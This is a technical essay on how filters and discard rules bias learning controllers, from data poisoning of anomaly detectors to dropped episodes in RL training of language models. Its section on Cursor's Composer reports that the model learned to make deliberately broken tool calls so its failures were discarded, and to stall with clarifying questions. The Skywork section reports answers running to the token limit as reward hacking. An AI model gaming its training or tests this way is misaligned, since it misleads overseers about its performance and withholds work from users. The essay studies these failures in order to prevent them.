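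*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far an attacker can move the average that a detector learns. The detector averages the points it has accepted and rejects any new point farther than a fixed radius from that average. The attacker does best by placing each point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction he wants the average to move. If he supplies all the data and the detector averages over a fixed window of n points, i attack points move the average by i/n radii.

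This formula reproduces the response-time example. The radius is 15 ms, and an update step of 0.1 corresponds to a window of 10. Moving the estimate by 30 ms, or 2 radii, therefore takes 20 readings at the edge, as in the table above. If the learner gives equal weight to every reading it has accepted, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, and the same move takes 64 readings. But such a learner adapts more and more slowly to real change, which defeats the purpose of learning online.

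The attacker can move the estimate much less if he supplies only a share ν of the readings, because genuine readings keep pulling it back. The expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long he continues. He would need two-thirds of all readings to hold the estimate at 130 ms. With 5%, he could move it by less than 1 ms.

This limit assumes the learner keeps accepting genuine readings. As the gate moves, it may start to reject them, which raises the attacker's share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set share of genuine points, it stops learning or reloads an earlier, safe state. With a cap of 0.5% and an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the limit on the expected shift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

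Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web requests to a research institute, using 20 real exploits as the attacks that the poisoning was meant to hide. The calculated share of traffic that an attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The cap on false alarms is harder to apply in a controller, because someone has to know which rejected points were genuine. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, but a controller that adapts every second cannot wait that long.

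This research is more than a decade old, and its detectors are simple. Some later work extended the counting to other detectors. For example, the dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples that would defeat each of three widely used methods. Other researchers changed what the filter compares a reading with.

### Judging a reading by its effect on the model

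Nelson and colleagues proposed filtering an email spam detector's training messages by their effect on the model. The filter trains the model with and without a message, compares the two versions on held-out messages with trusted labels, and rejects the message if including it lowers accuracy by more than a set amount.

In the response-time example, where the held-out readings average 100 ms, this rule works well against gradual drift. The first false reading moves the estimate from 100 to 101 ms and raises the mean squared error on the held-out set by 1. If the rule accepts that reading, the next raises the error by about 3 and the one after by about 5, because the estimate is moving further from a fixed set. But a true jump to 130 ms raises the error by 9 at the first reading, so the rule rejects that too and keeps the estimate near 100 ms until someone replaces the held-out set. Refreshing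 the set automatically with accepted readings would bring back the original problem, since the set would drift along with the estimate.

Small effects are also hard to measure. The average of 100 held-out readings with a standard deviation of 5 ms is typically off by about 0.5 ms. If that average is 100.5 ms, moving the estimate from 100 to 101 ms doesn't change the measured error. Testing every reading this way also means training the model twice per reading, which is practical only for a small model or a slow stream.

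Zhao and colleagues used a second model to filter incoming labels, and trained the main model only on those the filter classified as clean. With 40% of labels wrong, filtering raised accuracy from 92.27% to 98.95% at recognising attacks on internet-connected devices, and from 71.02% to 85.03% at predicting how tasks on a computing cluster would end. Asking an expert for the true labels of doubtful cases raised accuracy on the second problem further, to 90.77%. The wrong labels in these tests were random and spread evenly over the other classes. Errors biased in one direction would be harder to catch, because a filter model can learn them as if they were correct.

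### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold accepts less corrupted data but rejects more good data. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove bounds on this tradeoff in a related problem. A learner has to classify T inputs, any number of which an adversary may have planted, and it may abstain when an input looks suspicious. Abstaining counts as an error only if the input is genuine. If the learner doesn't know how genuine inputs are distributed, and the adversary fixes the planted inputs in advance, the learner can hold its mistakes to the order of T^α and its wrong abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α). The designer can choose any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, and d measures the complexity of the rule to be learned. No learner can do better on both counts by more than a constant factor. For a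 simple rule (d = 1) and 10,000 inputs, this means roughly 100 of each at α = 1/2, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 wrong abstentions at α = 1/4.

If the learner does know the distribution of genuine inputs, the same rule makes at most 32 mistakes on the same 10,000 inputs and, on average, at most two wrong abstentions. The proof assumes that the learner always receives correct labels, which a faulty sensor would not provide, so these numbers don't apply directly to a controller. They do suggest that knowing a few reliable facts about clean data helps more than carefully tuning the cutoff.

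A controller can get such facts from an outside reference, a measurement that depends on neither the learner's prediction nor its gate. For response times, another machine could send and time a test request once a minute. If the controller raises an alarm whenever the estimate is more than 15 ms from the latest reference, it will catch the gradual series after about 15 readings, halfway to 130. The lending controller can get a reference by leaving the customer all 10 cores in a few randomly chosen windows and skipping the outlier filter for those windows.

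The cutoff should come from readings collected over a trusted period that includes busy hours, because real data rarely follows a normal distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues found that their model's errors had longer tails than a normal distribution, and based their threshold on the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. On Laplace data, a three-sigma cutoff rejects 1.4% of good readings, about five times the rate on normal data.

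A cap on consecutive rejections deals with lock-in. If good readings independently fail a three-sigma gate 0.27% of the time, three in a row will fail by chance about once every two months at ten readings a second. A run of three is therefore strong evidence that either the instrument or the world has changed. But unusual readings tend to come in bursts on real servers, so the engineer should count such runs in trusted data and set the cap above the longest run that occurs regularly.

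The reset rule determines what happens once the controller reaches the cap. Accepting the next reading automatically is dangerous, because an attacker could send a few wild values to reach the cap and then have the next one accepted. Reloading a safe state, as Kloft and Laskov do, is right after an attack but wrong after a true jump, when the controller needs to abandon its old estimate of 100 ms. It is safer to stop learning, switch to a cautious default action and take a reference measurement. If the reference agrees with the rejected readings, the learner restarts from their median with a wide gate. If it agrees with the old estimate, the learner keeps that estimate and someone inspects the instrument. When no reference is available, the scatter of the rejected readings can help distinguish a jump from a fault, since readings after a real jump to 130 ms should still scatter by about 5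 ms, whereas a stuck counter repeats the same number. An attacker can fake the scatter, so this check helps only against faults.

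## Finding out whether rejection depends on the controller's actions

Discarding good readings biases the learner's average if the discarded readings differ from the ones the filter keeps. A short formula gives the size of this bias.

### The size of the bias

Let Y be the outcome of an observation, and let K be 1 if the filter keeps the observation and 0 if it discards it. With enough data, the average of the kept outcomes approaches E[Y | K = 1], the expected value of Y among kept observations. The product YK equals Y for a kept observation and 0 for a discarded one, so

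E[Y | K = 1] = E[YK] / P(K = 1).

The covariance of Y and K measures how far they rise and fall together:

Cov(Y, K) = E[YK] − E[Y] × P(K = 1).

Dividing the covariance by P(K = 1) and substituting the first equation gives

E[Y | K = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, K) / P(K = 1).

The left side is the bias, the mean of the kept outcomes minus the true mean. It is zero only if Y and K are uncorrelated, and it is negative if the filter tends to discard high outcomes.

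The bias also equals the share of observations discarded × (kept mean − discarded mean). In the earlier example of late records, the age check discarded 10% of windows, all of which needed 8 cores, and the kept windows averaged 3.33 cores. The bias was therefore 0.1 × (3.33 − 8), or −0.47 cores.

A low rejection rate keeps the bias in the average small unless the rejected outcomes are extreme, like the earlier reward of 20 that occurred 5% of the time. Rejecting only those observations gives a bias of 0.05 × (0 − 20) = −1, which lowers the estimated mean from 1 to 0.

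### When discarding is harmless

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, and the retention probability shows which kind a filter produces.

Data is missing completely at random if every observation is equally likely to be kept. The covariance is then zero, and the only loss to the learner is a smaller sample. The invalid readings in the SmartOverclock experiment were of this kind, because the experimenters injected them at random.

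Data is missing at random if the retention probability depends only on variables available to the learner for every observation, such as the context and the action. The name is confusing because the losses can follow a strict pattern. Suppose a processor completes 3 billion instructions per second at 1.5 gigahertz and 4 billion at 2.3, and spends half its time at each speed. If the driver loses half the readings at 2.3 gigahertz, the overall average falls from 3.5 billion to 3.33 billion. The average at each speed is still right, so a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each speed has no bias, though it learns more slowly about the higher speed.

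Data is missing not at random if the probability that the filter keeps an observation depends on the outcome, even among observations with the same context and action. The estimate for an individual action can then be wrong, and collecting more data through the same filter does not correct it.

A learner that estimates each action separately can tolerate action-dependent rejection, as long as the filter lets through some observations of every action and the learner accounts for any context that affects rejection. Bias arises when Y and K are correlated within a group of observations that the learner treats as alike.

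### Discarding saturated windows in the core-lending example

In the core-lending example, a window is saturated when the customer uses every core it has. Saturation censors the record of the customer's need. The controller can treat the clipped value as exact or discard the window. The customer's true mean need is 3.8 cores.

| Cores left | Windows saturated | Mean if clipped values are kept | Mean if saturated windows are discarded |
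|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 20% | 3.8 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0% | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With 5 cores left, the controller keeps the windows with a need Y of 2 or 4 (K = 1) and discards those with a need of 8 (K = 0). E[YK] is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, and P(K = 1) is 0.8. The covariance is 2.2 − 3.8 × 0.8 = −0.84. Dividing it by 0.8 gives a bias of −1.05, so the kept windows have a mean need of 2.75 instead of 3.8.

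Discarding saturated records underestimates the mean more than clipping them does, whatever the distribution of needs. Every kept record lies below the limit, so adding the saturated records back at the limit raises the average. The average still cannot exceed the true mean, because clipped values never exceed the true needs. Discarding also removes some correct records. With 8 cores left, a need of exactly 8 is recorded correctly, but the record looks the same as a clipped one, so the controller discards it.

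The error can also compound. Suppose the controller leaves the estimated mean plus one core, rounded up, and bases each estimate only on recent windows. If it starts by leaving 5 cores and discards saturated windows, it estimates 2.75 and leaves 4. The estimate then drops to 2.0, so the controller leaves 3 and stays there, and the customer is short of cores in half of all windows. A controller that kept the clipped values would estimate 3.2 and continue to leave 5.

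### Why SmartHarvest discards them anyway

SmartHarvest, the real system behind this example, does not train on saturated windows. It predicts the customer's peak use in the next window, and its predictions depend on what the customer has just been doing. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published for it works as follows:

1. Every 50 microseconds, the program counts the cores the customer is using, which gives up to 500 counts in a 25-millisecond window.
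2. If at least one of the customer's cores is idle at every count, the highest count is a usable label for the peak. The program trains the model on it, then predicts the next peak from the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the counts.
3. If every core is busy at any count, the program ends the window at once and skips the training step. It leaves the customer one core more than the highest use in the past second, up to the customer's full allocation.
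4. The program lends out the remaining cores and starts the next window.

The model estimates a cost for each possible number of cores and picks the number with the lowest cost. The cost rises with the size of the error, and leaving too few cores adds a fixed penalty equal to the customer's full allocation, here 10. Suppose each core of error costs 1, the controller left 5 cores, and the customer needed 8. If the label were the true peak, the model would learn that choosing 5 costs 3 + 10 = 13 and choosing 8 costs nothing. Because the label is clipped to 5, the model instead learns that choosing 5 costs nothing and choosing 8 costs 3.

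The clipped label therefore makes the model's underprediction look correct. This happens most often when the customer is busy, which is when the prediction matters most. The label also can't exceed the number of cores left, so the penalty for leaving too few would never apply to the number the controller had chosen.

This explains why a rule that is worse for a plain average can be better for SmartHarvest. If the recent counts show that the customer is in a busy phase, a clipped label lowers the prediction for busy phases towards the current allocation, while discarding the window leaves the prediction unchanged. But discarding gives the model no evidence of the higher need, so the model depends on the wider allocation in the next window to get it.

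The size of the step determines how soon that window reveals the peak. If the past second's highest use was 5 cores and the customer keeps needing 8, the program leaves 6 cores, then 7, 8 and 9. The model gets a usable label only at 9, when a core stays idle. Wang and colleagues also built a more aggressive version that returns every core at once, which would show the peak in the next window.

Even then, the new label describes the next window, so the saturated window's own peak remains unknown. In the running example, each window's need is independent of the last. Suppose the controller normally leaves 5 cores and returns all 10 for one window after each saturated one. For every 100 normal windows, it keeps 80 labels with a mean of 2.75 and gains about 20 from the wider windows with a mean of 3.8. The overall mean is 2.96, better than 2.75 but still well short of 3.8. Widening works better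 when a burst of demand lasts into the next window, because the new label then records the high need that could not be measured in the saturated window.

Demand can change quickly from one 25-millisecond window to the next. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler controller that left the customer as many cores as its last observed peak. On two of the four workloads, sudden jumps in demand raised tail latency (here, the response time that only 1% of requests exceed) by more than 50%. The published pseudocode also does not recompute the model's inputs after a saturated window, so it pairs the next usable peak with inputs from before that window.

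SmartHarvest gets some exact labels from a slower safeguard. When the customer's virtual cores wait too long for physical ones, SmartHarvest stops lending cores for 10 seconds, and the model keeps learning with all the customer's cores available. These labels are collected after long waits, so they don't represent ordinary demand. The complete system still kept the rise in tail latency to 10% or less in all its tests with customer workloads, and in the tests with one customer machine it lent an average of 1.5 to 3.5 cores.

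### What SOL's test of the rule measured

The SOL framework includes a second version of SmartHarvest, in which ValidateData rejects readings from saturated periods. Wang and colleagues ran this version with and without the rule on image recognition and translation workloads. Without the rule, the model consistently underpredicted the customer's need, and tail latency rose by as much as 40%, compared with well under 10% with the rule.

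This is good evidence that training on clipped peaks can hurt a real controller, but the comparison had only two versions and does not separate the effect of discarding data from the effect of widening the allocation. In SOL, rejecting data can also change the next action by triggering the cautious default decision. The SOL version took its model design and parameters from the original SmartHarvest. The published description does not establish whether the version without the rule still widened the allocation after a saturated window.

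Comparing controllers that keep the clipped labels with controllers that discard them, each with and without widening, would settle the question. Until someone runs that test, an engineer who copies the discard rule should copy the widening too. A learner could also use a saturated record as a lower bound on the need, as estimators for censored data do.

### Gates that keep only successes

Some filters reject an observation because its outcome was bad. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the filter keeps only successes, then K equals Y. For an action that succeeds with probability p, the covariance of K and Y is p(1 − p), and dividing by P(K = 1) = p gives a bias of 1 − p. The bias is therefore largest for the worst actions. An action that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time both have a 100% success rate in the kept data.

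A learner that imitates successful actions can still improve under such a gate. If a robot tries those two actions equally often, 75% of its successes come from the better one, so a robot that copies its successes will favour that action. But if it tries the worse action nine times as often, 75% of its successes come from the worse action, and it will favour that one instead. A policy can also learn to avoid penalties by getting its failures discarded, as Cursor's coding model did with invalid tool calls.

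A recent robot-learning system has a strict gate of this kind. Zhou and Miao (2026), in *EWAM*, add memory and error-correction layers to a pretrained robot controller and let the added parts learn during use. A run enters the training data only if it meets all six of these conditions:

- a safety score of at least 0.75;
- a task score of at least 0.80;
- a maximum gripper force of no more than 0.80;
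- a path no longer than 1.2 metres;
- a completion time of no more than 15 seconds;
- a set limit on a score for smoothness of movement.

The system logs the other runs for diagnosis but doesn't learn from them. On the task of putting a banana in a bowl, the original controller succeeded every time, averaging 25.6 seconds and a path of 1.81 metres. A successful run with those values would still fail the gate on both time and distance. On a harder block-stacking task, even the improved system averaged 28.6 seconds and 2.41 metres. Zhou and Miao chose the limits for the container tasks and call them specific to that setting. A gate with the same limits on every task would take most of its training data from the easy tasks.

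The improved system cut the average time on the banana task to 9.27 seconds, but the experiments don't show how much the gate contributed. Zhou and Miao removed the memory, the learning, the error correction and the rollback in separate tests, but never tested a version that learned from all its runs. Removing the learning raised the time to 46.53 seconds, slower than the original controller, so the increase is hard to attribute to the loss of learning alone. All the tests were in simulation.

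Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, compared two training methods directly, but in a different kind of system, a small language model that chooses among listed answers and gives a probability for each. The log recorded the model's choice and whether it was right, but not the correct answer when the choice was wrong. One method trained only on the confirmed answers. The other also used the failures, by minimising (r − p)², where p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer and r is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training on a failure lowers the probability of the answer that failed.

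The two tasks were sorting messages to a bank by purpose, with ten options for each message, and naming the emotion in a short text, with six options. The next table gives the results for 5,000 logged choices. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training data | Bank: accuracy | Bank: calibration error | Emotion: accuracy | Emotion: calibration error |
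|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.1% | 6.3 | 54.0% | 25.1 |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 7.8 | 61.5% | 25.6 |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 2.5 | 82.7% | 4.6 |
| Correct answer for every message | 94.6% | 2.2 | 87.1% | 4.1 |

The difference was larger on the emotion task, where 53% of the logged choices were wrong, so a success-only gate threw away more than half the log. On the bank task, 26% of the choices were wrong. With only 500 logged choices, the two methods were equally accurate on the bank task, but the one that used failures was already better calibrated.

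The success-only model trained on 3,342 confirmed answers to bank messages and reached 90.5%. A model given the correct answers to 1,800 unselected messages reached 92.4%. The success-only model did worse despite having nearly twice as many labels, which suggests that the selection lowered its score, although the two models also differed in the number of passes they made through their data.

For a controller that acts only when its confidence is high, calibration matters as much as accuracy. With a 95% confidence cutoff on the bank task, the success-only model answered 91.6% of messages and was wrong on about 6% of those, while the model that used failures answered 74.3% and was wrong on 1.4% of those.

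These experiments have several limits. Yuan ran the success-only method with a single random seed in each setting, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. That method also made more passes over its smaller dataset, which may explain part of its overconfidence. The feedback came from existing labels rather than users. On the bank task, one option, "other", was always wrong, and a model can learn that rule more easily from failures than from successes. Training used a fixed log, so the experiments did not test a model that chooses its own next observations.

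Training on failures can lower accuracy when the feedback is noisy. Yuan reversed 30% of the right-or-wrong marks on the bank task and trained the model to the end. The model memorised the errors, and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below that of the starting model. Stopping training when the model best predicted a held-out part of the log avoided this drop.

### Bias without any filter

An average can be biased even if the controller keeps every observation. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller tries it a second time only if the first reward was 1.

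| Rewards | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. If the first reward is 0, the average stays at 0 because the controller collects no more rewards, but if it is 1, the controller collects a second reward, which can pull the average back to 0.5. The rewards themselves are unbiased, since pooling them over many repetitions gives 0.75 ones in 1.5 trials per repetition, or one half. The bias appears when each run computes its own average, as a deployed controller does.

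In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove that the expected average of every action's rewards at a fixed time is at or below the action's true mean if two general conditions hold. The first, called Exploit, is that raising an action's average never makes the controller stop choosing it if everything else, including the number of samples, stays the same. The second is that when the controller passes over an action, that action's past rewards don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two actions, Exploit is enough. The expected average equals the true mean only if the number of times the controller tries the action doesn't depend on the rewards it gave.

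Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, its variant with random exploration, and a family of algorithms that favours actions with few samples because their true values are less certain. Nie and colleagues compared one of this family, lil' UCB, with the greedy rule in simulations of 500 rounds. The bias for the best action soon shrank to almost zero under lil' UCB, but it levelled off below zero under the greedy rule because in some runs the rule stopped choosing the best action after a bad start. Under both algorithms, the averages for inferior actions could stay too low for a long time.

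The direction of the bias can reverse. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, point out that the earlier theorem covers a single action and a time that are both fixed in advance. They regard the title of the earlier paper as misleading for practitioners, who often stop when the results look good and then report on the action with the highest average. If a controller tries the 0-or-1 action until it first gets a 1, the expected average is 0.69, above the true 0.5. Picking the action with the highest average has a similar effect, because that action has usually been lucky.

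For an action named in advance, a formula much like the one for filters gives the bias. Let M be the average reward and N the number of times the controller tried the action. Shin and colleagues show that

E[M] − true mean = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

In the first example, E[N] is 1.5 and the expected total reward, E[MN], is 0.75, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.375 × 1.5 = 0.1875. Dividing by 1.5 and changing the sign gives −0.125. When a high average leads to more trials, the covariance is positive and the average is too low, and the reverse holds when a high average ends the trials early.

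An engineer who finds a biased average therefore can't assume that the filter caused it, because the way the controller chooses actions could have produced the same error without the filter.

### Measuring the effect of the filter

The easiest test is to count rejections for each action. The counts should come from actions the controller chose at random, because in normal operation it leaves more cores when it expects more demand, which would mix the effect of the action with the effect of demand. If a filter rejects 5% of 1,000 observations under one action and 8% of 1,000 under another, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points. The 3-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if the observations are independent.

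Equal rejection rates don't prove that the filter is harmless. In the core-lending example, the controller discards 20% of windows whether it leaves 5 cores or 8, and in both cases it discards every window in which the customer needs 8. Comparing outcomes in the kept windows reveals more. The number of cores left doesn't change the customer's need, so the average need in the kept windows should be the same across randomly chosen allocations, but it is 2.0, 2.75 and 3.8 for 3, 5 and 10 cores. This comparison doesn't work for an outcome that the action changes, such as the instruction rate at different clock speeds.

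If the filter rejected an observation after measuring its outcome, as a success gate or an outlier filter does, the rejection log contains both Y and K. For each action, the engineer can compare the average of all valid records with the average of the kept ones. With an outlier filter, someone must first establish which rejected readings were valid. If the same adaptive process collected all the data, the average of all valid records may itself be wrong, but the comparison still shows how much bias the filter added.

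Censored outcomes have to be checked against reference data, because the log doesn't contain their true values. The controller can use the randomly chosen windows in which it leaves the customer all 10 cores, and work out which of them it would have discarded if it had left only 5. A hundred such windows take 2.5 seconds of running time. Their average is typically off by about 0.23 cores, so a bias of 1.05 cores would be easy to see. The engineer should fix the number of reference windows in advance, because stopping as soon as the answer looks clear would bias the reference data too.

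## Preventing the policy from learning to trigger the filter

The covariance formula gives the bias that a filter causes under a fixed policy. But a learner keeps changing its policy, and the filter can influence how it changes. If certain outputs cause the filter to discard an attempt, and a discarded attempt is penalized less than a likely failure, the learner will produce those outputs more often.

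### What a dropped episode is worth

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, together with the reward it earned. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms behind most reinforcement learning on language models, change the policy's parameters after each episode in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π.

R is the reward, π is the probability the policy assigned to the actions it took, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. The baseline b is a reference reward, which we assume for now is fixed in advance. The update makes an episode more likely if it earns more than b and less likely if it earns less.

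If the learner keeps every episode, the value of the baseline b does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so the terms containing b cancel on average, and the baseline only reduces noise. Dropping some episodes breaks this cancellation. An episode with R = b contributes zero to the update, so dropping an episode has the same effect as setting its R to b.

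Suppose that on some task the policy triggers the filter with probability q and otherwise makes an honest attempt, which earns V on average. Let a single parameter θ set the log-odds of triggering. A triggered episode contributes nothing. For an honest attempt, the derivative of log(1 − q) with respect to θ is −q, so the average update to θ is

(1 − q) × (V − b) × (−q) = q(1 − q)(b − V).

This is positive whenever V is less than b, so the policy triggers the filter more and more often on tasks where its expected reward is below the baseline. Even a policy with no representation of the filter can learn this, provided it sometimes triggers the filter by accident and responds differently to tasks it usually fails.

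For example, suppose a task has a success probability of 0.2, a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and a baseline of 0. Trying has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a rejected output counts as 0, so the learner shifts toward outputs that the filter rejects. If the designer scores rejected outputs −1 instead, the expected reward for trying is 0.4 higher than for being rejected.

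The same comparison works for any success probability p. Trying has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%, so if rejected outputs are dropped, the policy does better on those tasks by triggering the filter. If rejection scores −1 instead, trying is better on any task the policy has some chance of completing.

### Computing the baseline from kept episodes

Many systems calculate the baseline from recent rewards. If they average only the kept episodes, the update increases the average reward among those episodes, and the policy can raise that average by getting its failures dropped.

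Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.2. Honest attempts have expected rewards of 0.8 and −0.6, so the baseline, which is their average, starts at 0.1, and the policy learns to trigger the filter on the hard tasks. Once it always does so, only easy tasks remain in the average and the baseline rises to 0.8. A new task with a success rate of 0.85 has an expected reward of 0.7, which is also below the baseline. With a fixed baseline of 0, the policy would have kept attempting it.

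Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, avoids this comparison between tasks. It samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If the mean covers only the answers that the filter keeps, their rewards minus the mean add up to zero. The update then neither encourages nor discourages triggering the filter on that prompt, provided triggering is unrelated to how well the answer is going. If the model can detect partway through that an answer is going wrong, triggering the filter still raises the average reward of the remaining answers.

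### Cursor's broken tool calls

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has reported a case in which a model learned to get its own failures discarded. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the work of real users. Each training cycle has these steps:

1. Users work with the current version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from the interactions.
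2. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program updates all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle also means that nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

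Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue a deliberately broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by training on the broken calls as negative examples.

The policy-gradient explanation of this behaviour is not Cursor's own analysis. Cursor's account is self-reported and gives no derivation, reward values, baseline, or figures for how often the broken calls occurred before or after the fix. Cursor reports that in a live-user comparison for an earlier version, Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Those figures measure the effect of the whole method, not of the fix alone.

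Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploit is harder to get away with among real users than in simulation, because people trying to get work done notice it, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That is reasonable for exploits that earn an undeserved reward, but discarded calls are harder to notice because they never enter the reward. The training score can look healthy while the number of discarded calls rises, so someone has to count them separately.

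The same account describes a related problem that did not involve a filter. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, but does not explain what it changed.

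The same arithmetic applies here, since a question worth 0 scores higher than a risky edit worth −0.6. But scoring every question −1 would also suppress the useful ones. An alternative is to delay the reward until the user has answered and the model has made the edit, so that the question gets the same reward as the finished work.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes penalties, in a later model, for poor tool use such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. In long episodes, however, a penalty at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities.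 It then trained the model, at that step only, to move towards those probabilities without the hint. This makes the faulty call less likely.

### Masking answers that run too long

Language models in training have a token limit for each answer. An answer that reaches the limit stops before it gives a result, so it usually scores as wrong. Some developers mask these truncated answers by setting their contribution to the update to zero. Masking prevents training from penalizing good reasoning just because it was cut off, but it also removes the penalty for reaching the limit.

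The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests the baseline argument most directly. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 answers per prompt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. It compared no masking with two kinds of masking, one whose baseline included the truncated answers (at a reward of 0) and one whose baseline left them out. The next table shows how each method would treat a group of ten answers (three right, three wrong and four truncated) before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

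| Method | Baseline | Right | Wrong | Truncated | Truncation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Fell |
| Masking, baseline from all answers | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | In between |
| Masking, baseline from finished answers | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Rose steadily |

When the baseline is computed from all answers, a finished answer gains 0.2 on average, so the model still has some incentive to finish. Computing the baseline from only the finished answers reduces that average gain to zero, and an answer that is going wrong then does better if it never ends.

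Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers. Under the finished-only baseline, the accuracy of finished answers rose while overall accuracy fell. The Skywork report says this appears to be a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the set-up. In tests with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which lets most answers finish, all three methods reached the same accuracy on competition mathematics. The unmasked model used fewer tokens, and Skywork left masking out of its final training.

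Other experiments found benefits from masking, mostly under short token limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking stabilised training and improved performance in the early stages, when limits were short. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the model trained without masking gave shorter answers and scored higher, particularly on coding. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it helped little and answers were longer. Cursor saw no benefit in small-scale tests and chose not to mask.

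The pattern plausibly arises because the length limit affects which kinds of answers get truncated. Under a short limit, many truncated answers would have been right if they had been allowed to continue, so a negative score is often unfair. Under a long limit, more of them are repetitive or making no progress, and masking removes a penalty they deserve. The Skywork result doesn't fit this explanation well, since masking gave no lasting advantage there despite the short limit.

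Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried to separate these cases with a conditional mask for coding models. A truncated answer qualifies for masking only if it isn't marked incorrect and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and only a random share of qualifying answers is masked. A model therefore cannot avoid a low score by repeating itself until it hits the limit. Masking every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then decline, while the conditional mask gave steadier training and better final performance. The conditional mask still encouraged longer answers, however. Even when it masked only 30% of qualifying answers, answer length grew about as fast as when every truncated answer was masked.

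### Dropping groups with identical rewards

If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group adds nothing to GRPO's policy gradient. Dropping such groups, as Skywork does, therefore creates no new incentive of the kind derived above. But the training objective can also contain other terms, such as one that rewards varied output, and these still apply to groups with equal rewards. Skywork's reason for dropping these groups is that they give the other terms too much weight and may make training unstable.

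When all the answers in a group fail, the baseline equals their reward, so the group produces no signal against whatever the model did. With 16 answers per group, this happens 85% of the time if the success rate is 1%, and less than 3% of the time if it is 20%.

Skywork also removes whole prompts. Before training, it discards prompts that the starting model always or never solves. At the start of each later stage, it discards prompts that the model solved every time in the previous stage. This focuses computation on problems the model can still learn from, but the training data won't show whether the model gets worse at the discarded prompts. Keeping a small random sample of solved prompts for testing would reveal such a decline.

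Groups with nearly identical rewards cause a different problem. Suppose 15 of 16 answers earn 1.00 and the last earns 0.99 because it was slightly too long. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last answer a score of −3.9, the same score it would get with a reward of 0. A rule that drops only groups with identical rewards would keep this one. Cursor omits the division to avoid this problem.

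### Excluding episodes flagged as cheating

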